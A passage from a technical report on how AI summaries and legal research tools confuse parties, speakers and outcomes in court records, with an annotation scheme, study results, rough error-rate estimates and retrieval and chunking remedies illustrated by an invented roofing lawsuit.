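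For court records, the working kinds are the better primary labels because they identify how the summary changed a person's role. A second column for the FRANK type is worth adding if the results will be compared with published ones or help choose an automatic metric, since metrics differ in which FRANK types they detect.

### A procedure for annotators

The procedure below is a proposal based on the difficulties above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Two annotators should work through it separately.

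1. Read the summary before the record. Write a name above every pronoun and party label, using only the summary. If a reference could mean two people, mark it as unclear.
2. Divide the summary into claims and match each one to an event in the record. Use the sum, date or reason to choose between similar events. If "Finch sued Alder" could mean the counterclaim, mark the claim as unclear too.
3. Look up every person and organization. Anyone who appears nowhere in the record is an outside insertion.
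4. If the claim reports what someone alleged, argued, testified or held, check whose statement it was. A wrong or missing speaker is a speaker error. This step comes before the next because a statement credited to the wrong person would otherwise look like a party substitution.
5. For any other event, compare the agent and the patient with those in the record. If the two have changed places, the error is a role reversal. If someone else from the record has taken a party's place, it is a party substitution.
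6. Check each person's legal standing and the outcome. "Charged", "convicted" and "acquitted" are not interchangeable, and a mistake here is a status error.
7. Put any remaining false role under "other participant error", with a note. Grant's supposed report to the police belongs here. So does "Alder and Dunmore sued Finch", which adds a plaintiff without replacing one.

A sentence can need two labels because it contains two mistakes. Pagnoni and colleagues let annotators give one sentence several labels, and Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) do the same for summaries of conversations in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*. After choosing a label, the annotator should correct that mistake and read the claim again. For example, correcting the name in "The court convicted Leo Grant of forging invoices" gives "The court convicted Paul Reyes of forging invoices",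 which is still wrong, so the original claim contains both a party substitution and a status error.

In other cases, two labels fit a single mistake. "The State charged Leo Grant with forging invoices" could be a party substitution or a status error, since Grant was a witness and Reyes was the person charged. Because the sentence is about the forgery charge, the annotator should keep that event fixed and correct the person. Replacing Grant's name with Reyes's makes the sentence true, so "party substitution" is the only label needed.

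If the annotators disagree about whether a claim is wrong, a third annotator can decide after hearing both, as in Wang and colleagues' study. If they agree that it is wrong but can't agree on the kind of error, they should count it as a participant error and record the kind as disputed.

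## What studies of legal summaries and answers have found

Most of the studies below count errors of every kind together and give a few examples, some involving participants. None reports how often an AI system reverses the parties to a case. The examples show that models do put the wrong people in legal roles, and one small sample supports a rough estimate of how often. Many of the models are well behind today's best, so each result appears with the name of its model.

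### Lawyers reported as parties

Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023), in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement*, had four language models summarize 100 judgments of the Supreme Court of India. Two were OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran ChatGPT, and text-davinci-003. The other two, Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED, were smaller models trained on US securities cases. The judgments averaged about 4,800 words, more than some of the models could take in at once, so each model summarized them in pieces of up to 1,024 words, and software joined the summaries.

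In its summary of a contempt-of-court case, GPT-3.5 Turbo named four people as the appellants and reported that they were guilty and had been sentenced. The four were the appellants' lawyers. The judgment listed their names followed by the words "for the appellants", which a lawyer would read as a list of counsel. This report classifies the error as a party substitution.

Deroy and colleagues also calculated what share of the people, organizations and other entities named in each summary appeared in the judgment. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 91.7% with the prompt that produced the error about the lawyers, and no other model or prompt did better. The measure can't detect that error because the lawyers' names are in the judgment.

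The measure is better at detecting names from outside the case. Legal-LED had the lowest average, 72.0%, and its summaries of Indian cases mentioned American courts. In one summary, a Madras judge granted an asset freeze to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had nothing to do with the case. The summary called the judge M.K. Ramaswami, combining the names of the real judge, V. Ramaswami, and one of the lawyers, M.K. Ramamurthi. Legal-Pegasus made a different kind of mistake in a tax case, naming the same firm as both the seller and the buyer of some castor oil.

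Further training on 7,030 Indian judgments and their summaries improved Legal-LED. Deroy and colleagues no longer saw American courts in its summaries, and its average for names rose to 82.8%. One of its sentences still read "the Court was right in holding that the Court was wrong", without identifying either court.

Deroy and colleagues did not report counts for any of these error types. They concentrated on sentences that had scored badly on automatic checks, including sentences with names or numbers that do not appear in the judgment. That method is more likely to find material added from outside the judgment than swaps between people named in it.

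### Losers reported as winners

In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) asked second- and third-year law students to read US Supreme Court opinions and look for errors in five summaries of each. They did not tell the students who or what had written the summaries. GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version) wrote one, and Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on the Court's official summaries, wrote another. Humans wrote the other three: the official summary, one from the legal publisher Westlaw and one from the website Oyez.

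The students completed 57 readings across 33 cases and reported every false statement they noticed. About 20% of the Mistral summaries contained at least one, and the students found ten in total. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were about as accurate as the official ones and those from Oyez. But 57 readings are too few to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% one, and the count excludes any false statements the students missed.

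Heddaya and colleagues print six of the errors. Four involve participants, and the last column of the table lists their working kinds.

| Model | Statement in the summary | What the opinion contains | Working kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | A trial court ruled for a prisoner who was challenging a death sentence | The court rejected every ground of the challenge | Status error |
| Mistral 7B | A man who had applied to a law school was Black | The opinion strongly implies that he was white, since he was not a "minority applicant" | Other participant error |
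| Mistral 7B | A suspect spent five to seven days incommunicado after signing a statement | The suspect testified to this, and counted the days from his arrest | Speaker error, plus a wrong date |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The Court rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol | The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the interest was valid | Speaker error |

The first error is the most serious for a reader who wants to know who won. The third is easier to miss. Heddaya and colleagues correctly list it as a mistake about time, but the summary also presents the suspect's testimony as fact, and a count by their categories would not include that second mistake.

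The Mistral model also scored best overall on automatic measures that compare a summary's wording with the official one. It had learned to imitate the style of the Court's summaries, but its own were less accurate.

A small informal test found reversed outcomes in more recent tools. Navarro, in *Can AI Write Case Summaries Like ICLE?*, compared ten summaries by Michigan's Institute of Continuing Legal Education with versions from the free editions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Claude reported when it could not open an opinion, but at other times it reversed a court's holding or guessed the subject from the case's title alone. Gemini sometimes changed the type of case, for example from child welfare to probate. Navarro gives no counts or model versions. The tools did not always have the opinion, so some of these summaries are closer to ChatGPT's answer about Mark Walters, which it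 wrote from a link, than to summaries grounded in the text of an opinion.

### Arguments reported as rulings

Speaker errors are the best documented of the five kinds, mainly because of a study of commercial research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three products that use RAG, between March and May 2024. They registered the questions with the Open Science Foundation beforehand so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. The questions were about the law and decided cases, so the study tested answers, not summaries of a supplied file. Westlaw's product appeared to run on GPT-4, and little is public about how the other two worked.

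Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it. They count refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lack citations for their main points. The last column of the table shows the share of each product's hallucinated answers caused at least partly by faulty reasoning about the retrieved text.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated answers with a reasoning error |
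|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Just over 1 in 6 | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | Just over 1 in 6 | 49% |

Answer length explains part of the difference in error rates. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and longer answers have more room for errors. The error rate per answer is therefore a poor guide to the error rate per claim.

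The hallucinated answers fell into four groups. Some misstated what a court had decided, some confused the people and institutions involved in a case, some ignored which courts outrank which, and some contained invented text. Magesh and colleagues call the second group a failure to distinguish between "legal actors", and their two examples both come from Westlaw's product:

- In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game *Second Life*, the answer was that the court had recognized players' full rights in their digital creations. The cited passage described an announcement by Linden, the defendant.
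- In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, the answer was that a federal appeals court had recognized a statute as unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the court rejected the argument.

The *Linden* answer presents a company's policy as a ruling. The *Old Rock* answer also reverses the result, because it attributes the losing side's argument to the court that rejected it. The equivalent error in a summary of the Alder record would be "The court held that Finch owed Alder $48,000."

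Magesh and colleagues give no rate for confusion between legal actors. They cite the *Linden* answer as an example of a reasoning error, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, or about a fifth of all its answers. An unknown share of that fifth involved confusion between legal actors. A count of those cases would still miss some speaker errors. For example, one Westlaw answer credited a ruling by a panel of judges to the full appeals court, which had overruled the panel, but Magesh and colleagues discuss that answer under the ranking of courts.

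Errors about participants can also begin at the search stage. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case called *Luther v. Locke*. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search matched the judge's name to that of the plaintiff, William Luther. The answer also implied that Judge Ellis wrote the opinion, although Judge Brinkema wrote it.

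Accuracy was highest on the 22 questions with a false premise, and Lexis's and Westlaw's products often corrected the premise. They may therefore correct a user who asks why Finch sued Alder over unpaid invoices when she didn't. However, most of these questions were about points of law, not the roles of named people.

Two studies from outside the United States include examples of similar errors. *DRAssist* (2025), which tested models including Llama and Mistral on legal disputes, reproduces an incorrect summary of an insurance claim. The summary lists among the insurance company's arguments that the driver had a valid licence and that the company had this in writing. That point helps the customer, so the model most likely put it on the wrong side.

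In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), models had to judge summaries of Korean court decisions. In one case, South Korea's Supreme Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. Here the model missed a speaker error rather than writing one, but this matters to anyone who plans to have one model check another's work.

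### Tests of newer models

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 legal agents, systems that plan their work and can call on search tools, with 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The underlying models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the paper's 27 error types, "party confusion", comes close to role reversal. It covers mix-ups of the parties' identities, positions in the case, or rights and duties. The paper's examples are reversing Party A and Party B, and treating an agent as the principal (the person the agent acts for).

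The main results combine party confusion with 18 other errors of legal substance. At least one of the 19 occurred in 88–94% of attempts, depending on the system. That range is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Zhou and colleagues chose hard questions. They kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had failed it on all four tries.

They also found that, on questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct responses still contained at least one substantive legal error in their reasoning. A correct outcome is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a response is right. For example, a summary may correctly report that Finch won but name the wrong plaintiff.

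*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (November 2026) tested the newest models of any study covered here. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5, acted as judges in cases where a lawyer's submission contained a planted error. The error carried over into 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%, 95% interval 2.0% to 3.9%). Three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced 81 of those 111 rulings.

This figure concerns the same weakness as the *Old Rock* answer, which attributed a lawyer's words to the court, though it is not a rate of participant errors. The low figure suggests that recent models are good at avoiding this mistake when they are given the correct record, but they may also have remembered some of the cases, as the paper acknowledges.

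However, the models rarely mentioned the lawyer's mistake. They named and corrected it in only 9% of rulings, and in 25% when the prompt stated the judge's obligation. Claude Opus 5 did so in 53% of rulings without that statement and 84% with it. A summary that leaves out a lawyer's mistake can be right about the case and still leave its reader unaware that one filing contradicts the rest of the record.

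### A rough estimate of the rate

*CanLegalRAGBench*, the Canadian test in which an answer presented a minority opinion as the majority's, has the only figures here that allow an estimate. Three models answered up to 532 legal questions each. They worked from documents selected by legal experts in one condition and from the system's own search results in the other. Software split every answer into claims, and a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether the documents supported each one. The table gives the share of unsupported claims.

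| Model | Documents chosen by experts | Documents found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 25.1% | 29.0% |

Many of these unsupported claims were harmless. The researchers read 25 from Gemma's answers in the first condition and 25 from Gemini's in the second. In the Gemini sample, 60% were checker errors, usually involving an introductory remark or a reasonable conclusion, and 40% were real hallucinations. The researchers estimated that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations. The low figure comes from applying that 40% to the lowest rate in the table, and the high figure from counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination.

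The Gemma sample is the relevant one for participant errors. The researchers gave its 25 claims 26 labels because one claim had two errors. Two of the labels (7.69%) were "entity confusion". In the published example, an answer gave the applicant a responsibility that the document assigned to a government commission. The checking software introduced a third mix-up when it replaced the government with the employer while rewording a claim.

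The share of all claims that confuse entities is the share that are unsupported multiplied by the share of those that confuse entities:

0.202 × 2/25 ≈ 0.016

That is about 1.6% of claims, but the estimate is based on only two cases out of 25. The exact 95% interval for that fraction runs from about 1% to 26%, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5% of claims. The Gemini sample contained no entity confusion, which is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3% of claims, so the two samples do not conflict.

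The estimate also depends on which errors count as participant errors. Three more labels in the Gemma sample marked answers that gave too much authority to non-binding text, such as the minority opinion. Some of these are speaker errors. If all three are speaker errors in separate claims, five of the 25 claims involve participants, and the estimate rises to 4%, with an interval of about 1.4% to 8%. Both estimates leave out any swap that the checker accepted as supported, so the true rate could be higher. But Gemma 4-E4B is a small model, and the best systems of late 2026 may do considerably better. The sample also consists of answers to legal questions, and a summary of one case file may be easier or harder to get right.

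Small rates per claim add up over a whole summary. If each claim has a probability *p* of a participant error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary of *n* claims contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If errors were independent, a summary of 30 claims with an error rate of 1.6% per claim would have about a 38% chance of containing at least one error. The chance would be 6% at a rate of 0.2%, and 79% at 5%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Zhou and colleagues found that related legal errors tend to occur together, and a model that wrongly calls Finch the plaintiff in one sentence will probably do so again in the next. At the same rate per claim, this clustering would mean fewer faulty summaries, with more errors in each.

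A range from 6% to 79% is too wide to decide whether to rely on a system, but the estimate can be used to work out the size of a proper test. Measuring a rate near 1.6% to within half a percentage point requires about 2,400 claims, or 80 summaries of 30 claims each, and more if the errors cluster. The samples behind the estimate had 25 claims each.

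## Retrieving and preparing the record so that parties stay identifiable

Some participant errors begin before the model writes anything. The search may return a passage from the wrong case, or one in which the roles are reversed. Cutting a judgment into chunks can leave "the respondent" in one chunk and the respondent's name in another. A model can then summarize the passages it receives accurately and still misidentify the parties.

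### Same subject, opposite roles

One user in *CanLegalRAGBench* asks what happens to an ex-partner who keeps coming back into the user's house, even after the police got involved. Two of the search systems returned a passage about a 1991 murder investigation, in which the police entered the accused's home, an equipment trailer, without permission and arrested him. Both texts involve a home, an unwelcome entry and the police, but the user wants protection from an intruder, and in the retrieved case the police were the intruders. A third system returned a case about violence between partners that did not discuss entering a home.

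In *When Direction Matters*, Wu and Zhang (2026) measured this weakness directly, though not on legal texts. Each of their tests has one query and two documents that describe opposite relations, such as "A causes B" and "B causes A". Four instructions ask for one direction or the other, with two wordings for each direction. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first all four times, which random guessing would achieve in 6.25% of tests. Seven retrieval models passed an average of 1.5% of tests on template sentences and 8.4% on more natural text. When the instructions instead swapped which feature to include and which to exclude, the averages were 92.3% and 67.9%.

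A little algebra explains how a model can do worse than chance. Suppose one chunk describes Alder's claim against Finch and another describes Finch's counterclaim. Let *b* be the first chunk's average lead in similarity score, whichever claim the user asks about, and let *r* be the change in that lead caused by the direction of the question. Then:

- When the user asks about Alder's claim, the correct chunk leads by *r* + *b*.
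- When the user asks about Finch's counterclaim, the correct chunk leads by *r* − *b*.

Both searches succeed only if *r* is larger than the absolute value of *b*. With invented values of *b* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.02, the leads are 0.07 and −0.03, so the system returns Alder's claim both times. In the four models that Wu and Zhang analyzed this way, *r* was large enough in only 13.5–32.5% of the natural examples. More often, *r* had the right sign but was too small.

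*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compressing a whole text into one vector. That vector behaves roughly like a sum of the text's parts, which is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get similar vectors.

Retraining can help a search model detect role reversals, but it can also make ordinary searches worse. Wu and Zhang trained a model on five types of relation and tested it on a sixth. Its average pass rate on natural text rose from 9.9% to 70.1%, and reached 97.5% for the type that covers who acted on whom. Ralev and colleagues trained models to separate sentences with small differences in meaning, and the models' general search quality fell by 8–9% in three small models and by 40% in a larger one. Wu and Zhang tested their retrained models only on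 reversed relations, so their result does not rule out a similar loss. Anyone who retrains a search model for role reversals should test its ordinary searches too.

Ralev and colleagues recommend keeping the search broad and having a second model check the results word by word. MaxSim, a common method that matches each word to its closest counterpart, improved ordinary rankings but still scored sentences with swapped roles almost as high as true matches. A small network trained on the pattern of word matches distinguished the two much better.

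A summary of one lawsuit should cover both the claim and the counterclaim, so it is usually best to retrieve both. The system may keep only one of them, or pass on both without indicating which party made each.

### Chunk size and reranking

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks. *CanLegalRAGBench* compared 46 combinations of search method, embedding model and chunk size. For three embedding models, the table shows what share of the decisions listed by legal experts appeared in the top ten results.

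| Embedding model | 4,096 characters | 4,096, reranked | 8,192 characters | 8,192, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 36.5% | 38.4% | 39.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 44.9% | 42.2% | 37.3% | 42.3% |
| Kanon 2 | 33.6% | 36.4% | 35.2% | 40.6% |

Larger chunks helped two of the models and hurt the third. Reranking helped in every case except Gemini Embedding 2 with the smaller chunks. That combination produced the highest score, 45.6%, when, instead of reranking, a language model drafted an answer and the system searched again using the draft. Keyword search alone scored 19.3% at best.

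When experts reread the results of four systems for 30 questions, they found relevant decisions that the original expert list had left out. Adding those decisions lowered this score for most of the four systems but raised a score that also takes ranking into account. Neither score measures whether the parties in the retrieved decisions had the right roles. Wu and Zhang's tests are more informative on that point. Their best reranker passed 47% of the natural examples, far more than any of the seven retrieval models did.

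### Passages from the wrong document

A search can also return the right kind of document from the wrong file. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured the share of retrieved chunks that came from a document other than the one containing the answer. In a collection of 362 documents, the share was over 95% for questions about non-disclosure agreements, which are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates. For example, a question about a company called Evelozcity retrieved the heading of an agreement with ROI Corporation.

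To fix this, they had a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document and placed it at the top of every chunk from that document. This roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document, and the system then retrieved the right clause for the Evelozcity question. In the configuration they chose, about 19% of retrieved chunks still came from the wrong document.

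When chunks were lengthened from 500 to 800 characters with the same short summary, the share of retrieved text that came from the wrong document rose from 19% to 35%, so larger chunks are not a safe substitute for identifying the case. Plain summaries worked better than ones designed with legal experts to list the parties, obligations, exclusions and governing law. For the Evelozcity question, the expert version found the right agreement but returned its opening boilerplate. Reuter and colleagues suggest that dense summaries may be too specific or may overload a small embedding model. Their expert prompt asked for much more than names, so the result is weak evidence against a short list of parties.

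Matching keywords such as party names helped only slightly. When keyword matches made up three quarters of the retrieval score, the share of chunks from the wrong document fell from 19.3% to 18.2%, but the system found less of the relevant text.

Court files are easier to filter than contracts because each case has a docket number. Before comparing any vectors, a system can exclude every document with a different number, so other cases are removed rather than ranked lower. For example, a search limited to the Minnesota attorney general's two solar lawsuits would have returned nothing about Wolf River. Reuter and colleagues did not test such a filter, and they studied contracts and privacy policies, so its benefit for court records is inferred from how the filter works.

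The filter must allow for related cases. Alder's lawsuit, its appeal and the prosecution of Reyes would normally have three different case numbers. A search limited to the trial court's number would miss the appeal, and a search that covered all three without labelling them would mix two defendants, Finch and Reyes. It is safer for a person to approve the list of case numbers and for software to label every chunk with its case number and type of proceeding.

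### Labels without names

Even a search confined to the right case can return text that identifies nobody. Suppose it retrieves these two invented chunks from the Alder Roofing file:

> **Trial judgment, page 9:** The plaintiff's work was negligent. The court awards the defendant $30,000 on the counterclaim.

> **Appeal decision, page 4:** The appellant argues that the award is too high. The respondent asks this court to leave it in place.

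Neither chunk contains a name. The captions, which list the parties on the first page, are in other chunks. A model that knows only that Alder sued Finch can identify the parties in the first chunk but can't tell from the second who appealed. Since damages usually go to plaintiffs, the model might guess that the defendant appealed and write "Finch appealed the $30,000 award against her." That reverses both who won the award and who appealed. A search for "Mara Finch" might also miss both chunks.

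Larger chunks only partly solve this. The decisions in *CanLegalRAGBench* average 7,550 words, so chunks of 8,192 characters (roughly 1,400 words) still split an average decision into about six parts, and only the first is sure to include the caption. *StrucChunk* (2026) describes a method that splits legal documents at clause boundaries and starts each chunk with the headings above its clause. This keeps provisions whole, but the headings would have to include the caption to identify the parties.

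A party line at the top of each chunk addresses the problem more directly. For the appeal, a line of about 100 characters could read "Appeal. Appellant: Alder Roofing (plaintiff at trial). Respondent: Mara Finch (defendant at trial)." Given Reuter and colleagues' results, it may be best to search with a plain summary and add the party line only when the chunk goes to the model that writes the summary. None of these studies tested that combination.

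### Replacing labels with names

Another remedy is coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person or thing. Software can then replace "the respondent" or "she" with "Mara Finch" throughout the file.

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite general-interest documents this way. Search improved only slightly, with a largest average gain of 0.012 in the quality of the top result, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers improved more on some tests. On the Belebele reading test, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.8% for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and from 86.2% to 90.2% for its 7B version. On a set of yes-or-no questions, none of the seven models gained more than 0.3 percentage points. The benefit for a leading model in late 2026 could be small, since the larger models in the study generally gained less, but this expectation holds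 only when the name is somewhere in the text the model receives. No model can reliably infer from the appeal chunk alone that the respondent is Finch.

*CLAP* (2025) splits a document into chunks, then has a model replace pronouns and vague expressions in each chunk with explicit names. If the caption naming the parties is in another chunk, the rewriting model lacks the same information as the model that writes the summary. Court files therefore need the replacement done before chunking, or with a list of the parties supplied alongside each chunk.

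Meher and Domeniconi (2025), in *Inside CORE-KG*, tested coreference resolution on US court opinions about human smuggling. Their system extracts people, places, vehicles and other entities and links them in a network. It merges different references to the same entity, such as "Young", "the defendant" and "the driver", working through one type of entity at a time, starting with people. Without coreference resolution, the rate of duplicate entries was 28% higher. Even with it, 19 of the 60 entries in one case were duplicates.

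Counting duplicates shows when software has split one person into two, but not when it has merged two people into one. For a legal summary, a wrong merger is worse. If software merges a witness with the accused, the number of duplicates may fall even though the witness is now wrongly listed as charged with a crime.

Rewriting can also introduce errors that are hard to detect later. The checking software in *CanLegalRAGBench* introduced one when it replaced the government with the employer. If a tool wrongly replaces "the respondent" with "Alder Roofing" in the appeal, a summary can match the altered text and still be wrong. The system should keep the original wording next to the rewritten version and use the original for quotations and checks.

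### Building the party table

Party lines and name replacement both depend on knowing who holds which label. A party table records this for each proceeding:

| Label in the text | Civil trial | Appeal | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Alder Roofing | Alder Roofing, if the court keeps the trial labels | None |
| Defendant | Mara Finch | Mara Finch, if the court keeps the trial labels | Paul Reyes |
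| Third-party defendant | Dunmore Supply | Dunmore Supply, if the court keeps the trial labels | None |
| Appellant | None | Alder Roofing | None |
| Respondent | None | Mara Finch | None |

Software can draft the table by named entity recognition, which finds names in a text and sorts them into types. Kalamkar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Named Entity Recognition in Indian court judgments*, trained a system on judgments from 1950 to 2017 and tested it on later ones. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the names it marked that were correct) and recall (the share of the real names it found):

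F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The strict score in the next table requires the exact name and the right type. The lenient score also accepts a partly matching name.

| Role | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioner or appellant | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Respondent or defendant | 83.0 | 91.8 |
| Lawyer | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| Judge | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| Witness | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Most of the gap in scores between petitioners and respondents comes from incomplete names. Respondents in these cases were often public offices with long titles and addresses, and the system tended to miss a few words. The lenient scores are more relevant here, because a shortened name usually still identifies the party. But at a lenient score of about 92, the table still has too many mistakes to use unchecked, since one wrong entry could affect every chunk.

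The scores may not carry over to other courts. Kalamkar and colleagues left out captions that print the parties' names side by side, a layout that can scramble the text when software reads it line by line. Their categories also combine respondents with defendants, which works for Finch but would have failed if she had lost and appealed. Current language models may do better than this 2022 system, but a team should test them on captions from its own courts.

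Lawyers need their own list, separate from the parties. They made up 28% of the entries that annotators marked in the training captions, almost as many as the respondents. A system that does not separate lawyers from parties can confuse them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the contempt case when it reported four lawyers as the guilty appellants.

The following procedure combines these points, but it has not been tested as a whole:

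1. Take the parties from the docket and from the caption of the latest complaint, and compare the lists. Later filings may name only the first party on each side. Official databases have faults too, as Kalamkar and colleagues found with India's, which had gaps and misspellings.
2. Make a separate column for each proceeding, and note the date when anyone joined or left.
3. List the lawyers with their clients, and add witnesses such as Leo Grant, whom a caption does not name.
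4. Record the page that supports each entry, and have a person check the table before any software uses it.

The check takes little time compared with reading the whole file, and the same table can later guide the writing of the summary.

### People who share a name

Kalamkar and colleagues use a rule to carry roles from the caption into the rest of a judgment. If the caption lists Amit Kumar as the petitioner and a later sentence mentions an attack on "Amit Kumar", the software labels him as the petitioner there too. The rule requires an exact match, so it would miss "Mr Kumar". It would also give the petitioner's role to an unrelated person with the same full name.

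Surnames are riskier because two people in a case can share one. Meher and Domeniconi give the example of "Officer Lewis" and "Defendant Lewis", where only the title separates a police officer from the accused. Titles, first names, employers and the type of proceeding can help tell people apart, but a later sentence may include none of them.

A cautious rule is to replace a surname with a full name only when it could refer to just one person in that proceeding, and otherwise to leave the original wording and flag it for a person to check. Suppose the officer who investigated Paul Reyes was also called Reyes, and the transcript reads "Reyes admitted that he had copied the invoices." If this was the officer, he was describing how he handled the evidence, but software that changes the name to "Paul Reyes" makes the sentence look like a confession.

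## Writing the summary: why models exchange participants and what prompting can change

A model can receive the right passages and an accurate party table and still write that Finch sued Alder over the unpaid invoices. This error has three likely explanations: the model may represent roles weakly, it may favor events that usually happen over the one in the text, or knowledge from its training may override the record.

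### How strongly models represent roles

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for roles inside four models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7B) and Persimmon (8B). They wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four variants of each. For every sentence, they took the vector that a model computes to represent the whole sentence. They compared the base sentence's vector, *u*, with each variant's, *v*, by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

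cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

For comparison, 117 people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from the same collection. The last two columns rank the variants from most to least similar to the base sentence.

| Variant | Example | Roles | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | 1 | Joint 3 |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 2 | Joint 1 |
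| Synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 3 | Joint 1 |
| Synonyms, swapped and passive | The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | 4 | Joint 3 |

In all four models, the base sentence was closer to a version with the participants swapped than to a passive version describing the same event. People's ratings instead followed who did what to whom. Vocabulary may explain part of the difference, because the swapped sentence has the same words as the base, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

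A second experiment used 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Denning and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same roles, then tested it on structures it had not seen. Using the models' hidden units (the numbers that make up the sentence vectors), the classifier mostly scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

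Results were much better with some of BERT's attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws on the others. The best head reached 79%, and its verbs gave more weight to the agent than to the patient across most structures. As a rough human comparison, 70.3% of participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed ones. BERT can therefore extract roles, but they have little influence on its representation of the whole sentence.

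These models are small or old, and none had instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Only BERT's attention heads suited the method. Denning and colleagues also measured the models' representations rather than their answers, so the study does not show that a current chatbot would misread "The lawyer saved the author". The study is more relevant to the search failures in the previous section, because a search system compares one vector per chunk, whereas a model writing a summary can draw on every word.

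Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether models learn roles from ordinary training in predicting words or need special training. They trained four very small models on Wikipedia and tested them with questions such as "Who took a walk?" The largest, with 57 million parameters outside its word vectors, scored 44.7 out of 100 with its main layers frozen after ordinary training. An untrained model of the same design scored 26.1, and full training on role questions raised the score to 65.8. Ordinary training therefore taught the model something about roles, but much less than it could learn with full training on role questions.

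Court files also contain many names. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, match names with things. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model can find the answer by its position in the list. With 20 groups of names and things, position controlled the output at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the output in the middle, where the models relied more on a link between the paired words and a direct pointer to the answer.

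The experiment altered the models' internal states, so it doesn't show how often errors occur in normal use. But when the position signal was imprecise, the models' outputs clustered near the correct position in the list. In a long list, a model may therefore be most likely to replace a party with one listed nearby, which is a reason to summarize a large case one proceeding at a time.

### Expectations about who does what

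In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" They kept only sentence types that a model could already read reliably. Then they inserted sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model could ignore the arithmetic in one condition and had to solve it in another.

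Having to solve the sums widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although the last two stayed close to 100% accuracy. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the inserted sums hurt performance about as much whether or not the model had to solve them. Length alone seems to have a different effect. In *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024), accuracy fell on longer sentences, both plausible and implausible.

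GPT-4o often failed on passive sentences. Emura and Sugawara suggest that a model under load relies on the main words and neglects small ones such as "was" and "by". Without those two words, "Mara Finch was sued by Alder Roofing" becomes "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing", which reverses the roles but still sounds plausible. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also made more of these mistakes when the correct answer was "no", so "Who sued whom?" is probably a safer question than "Did Finch sue Alder?"

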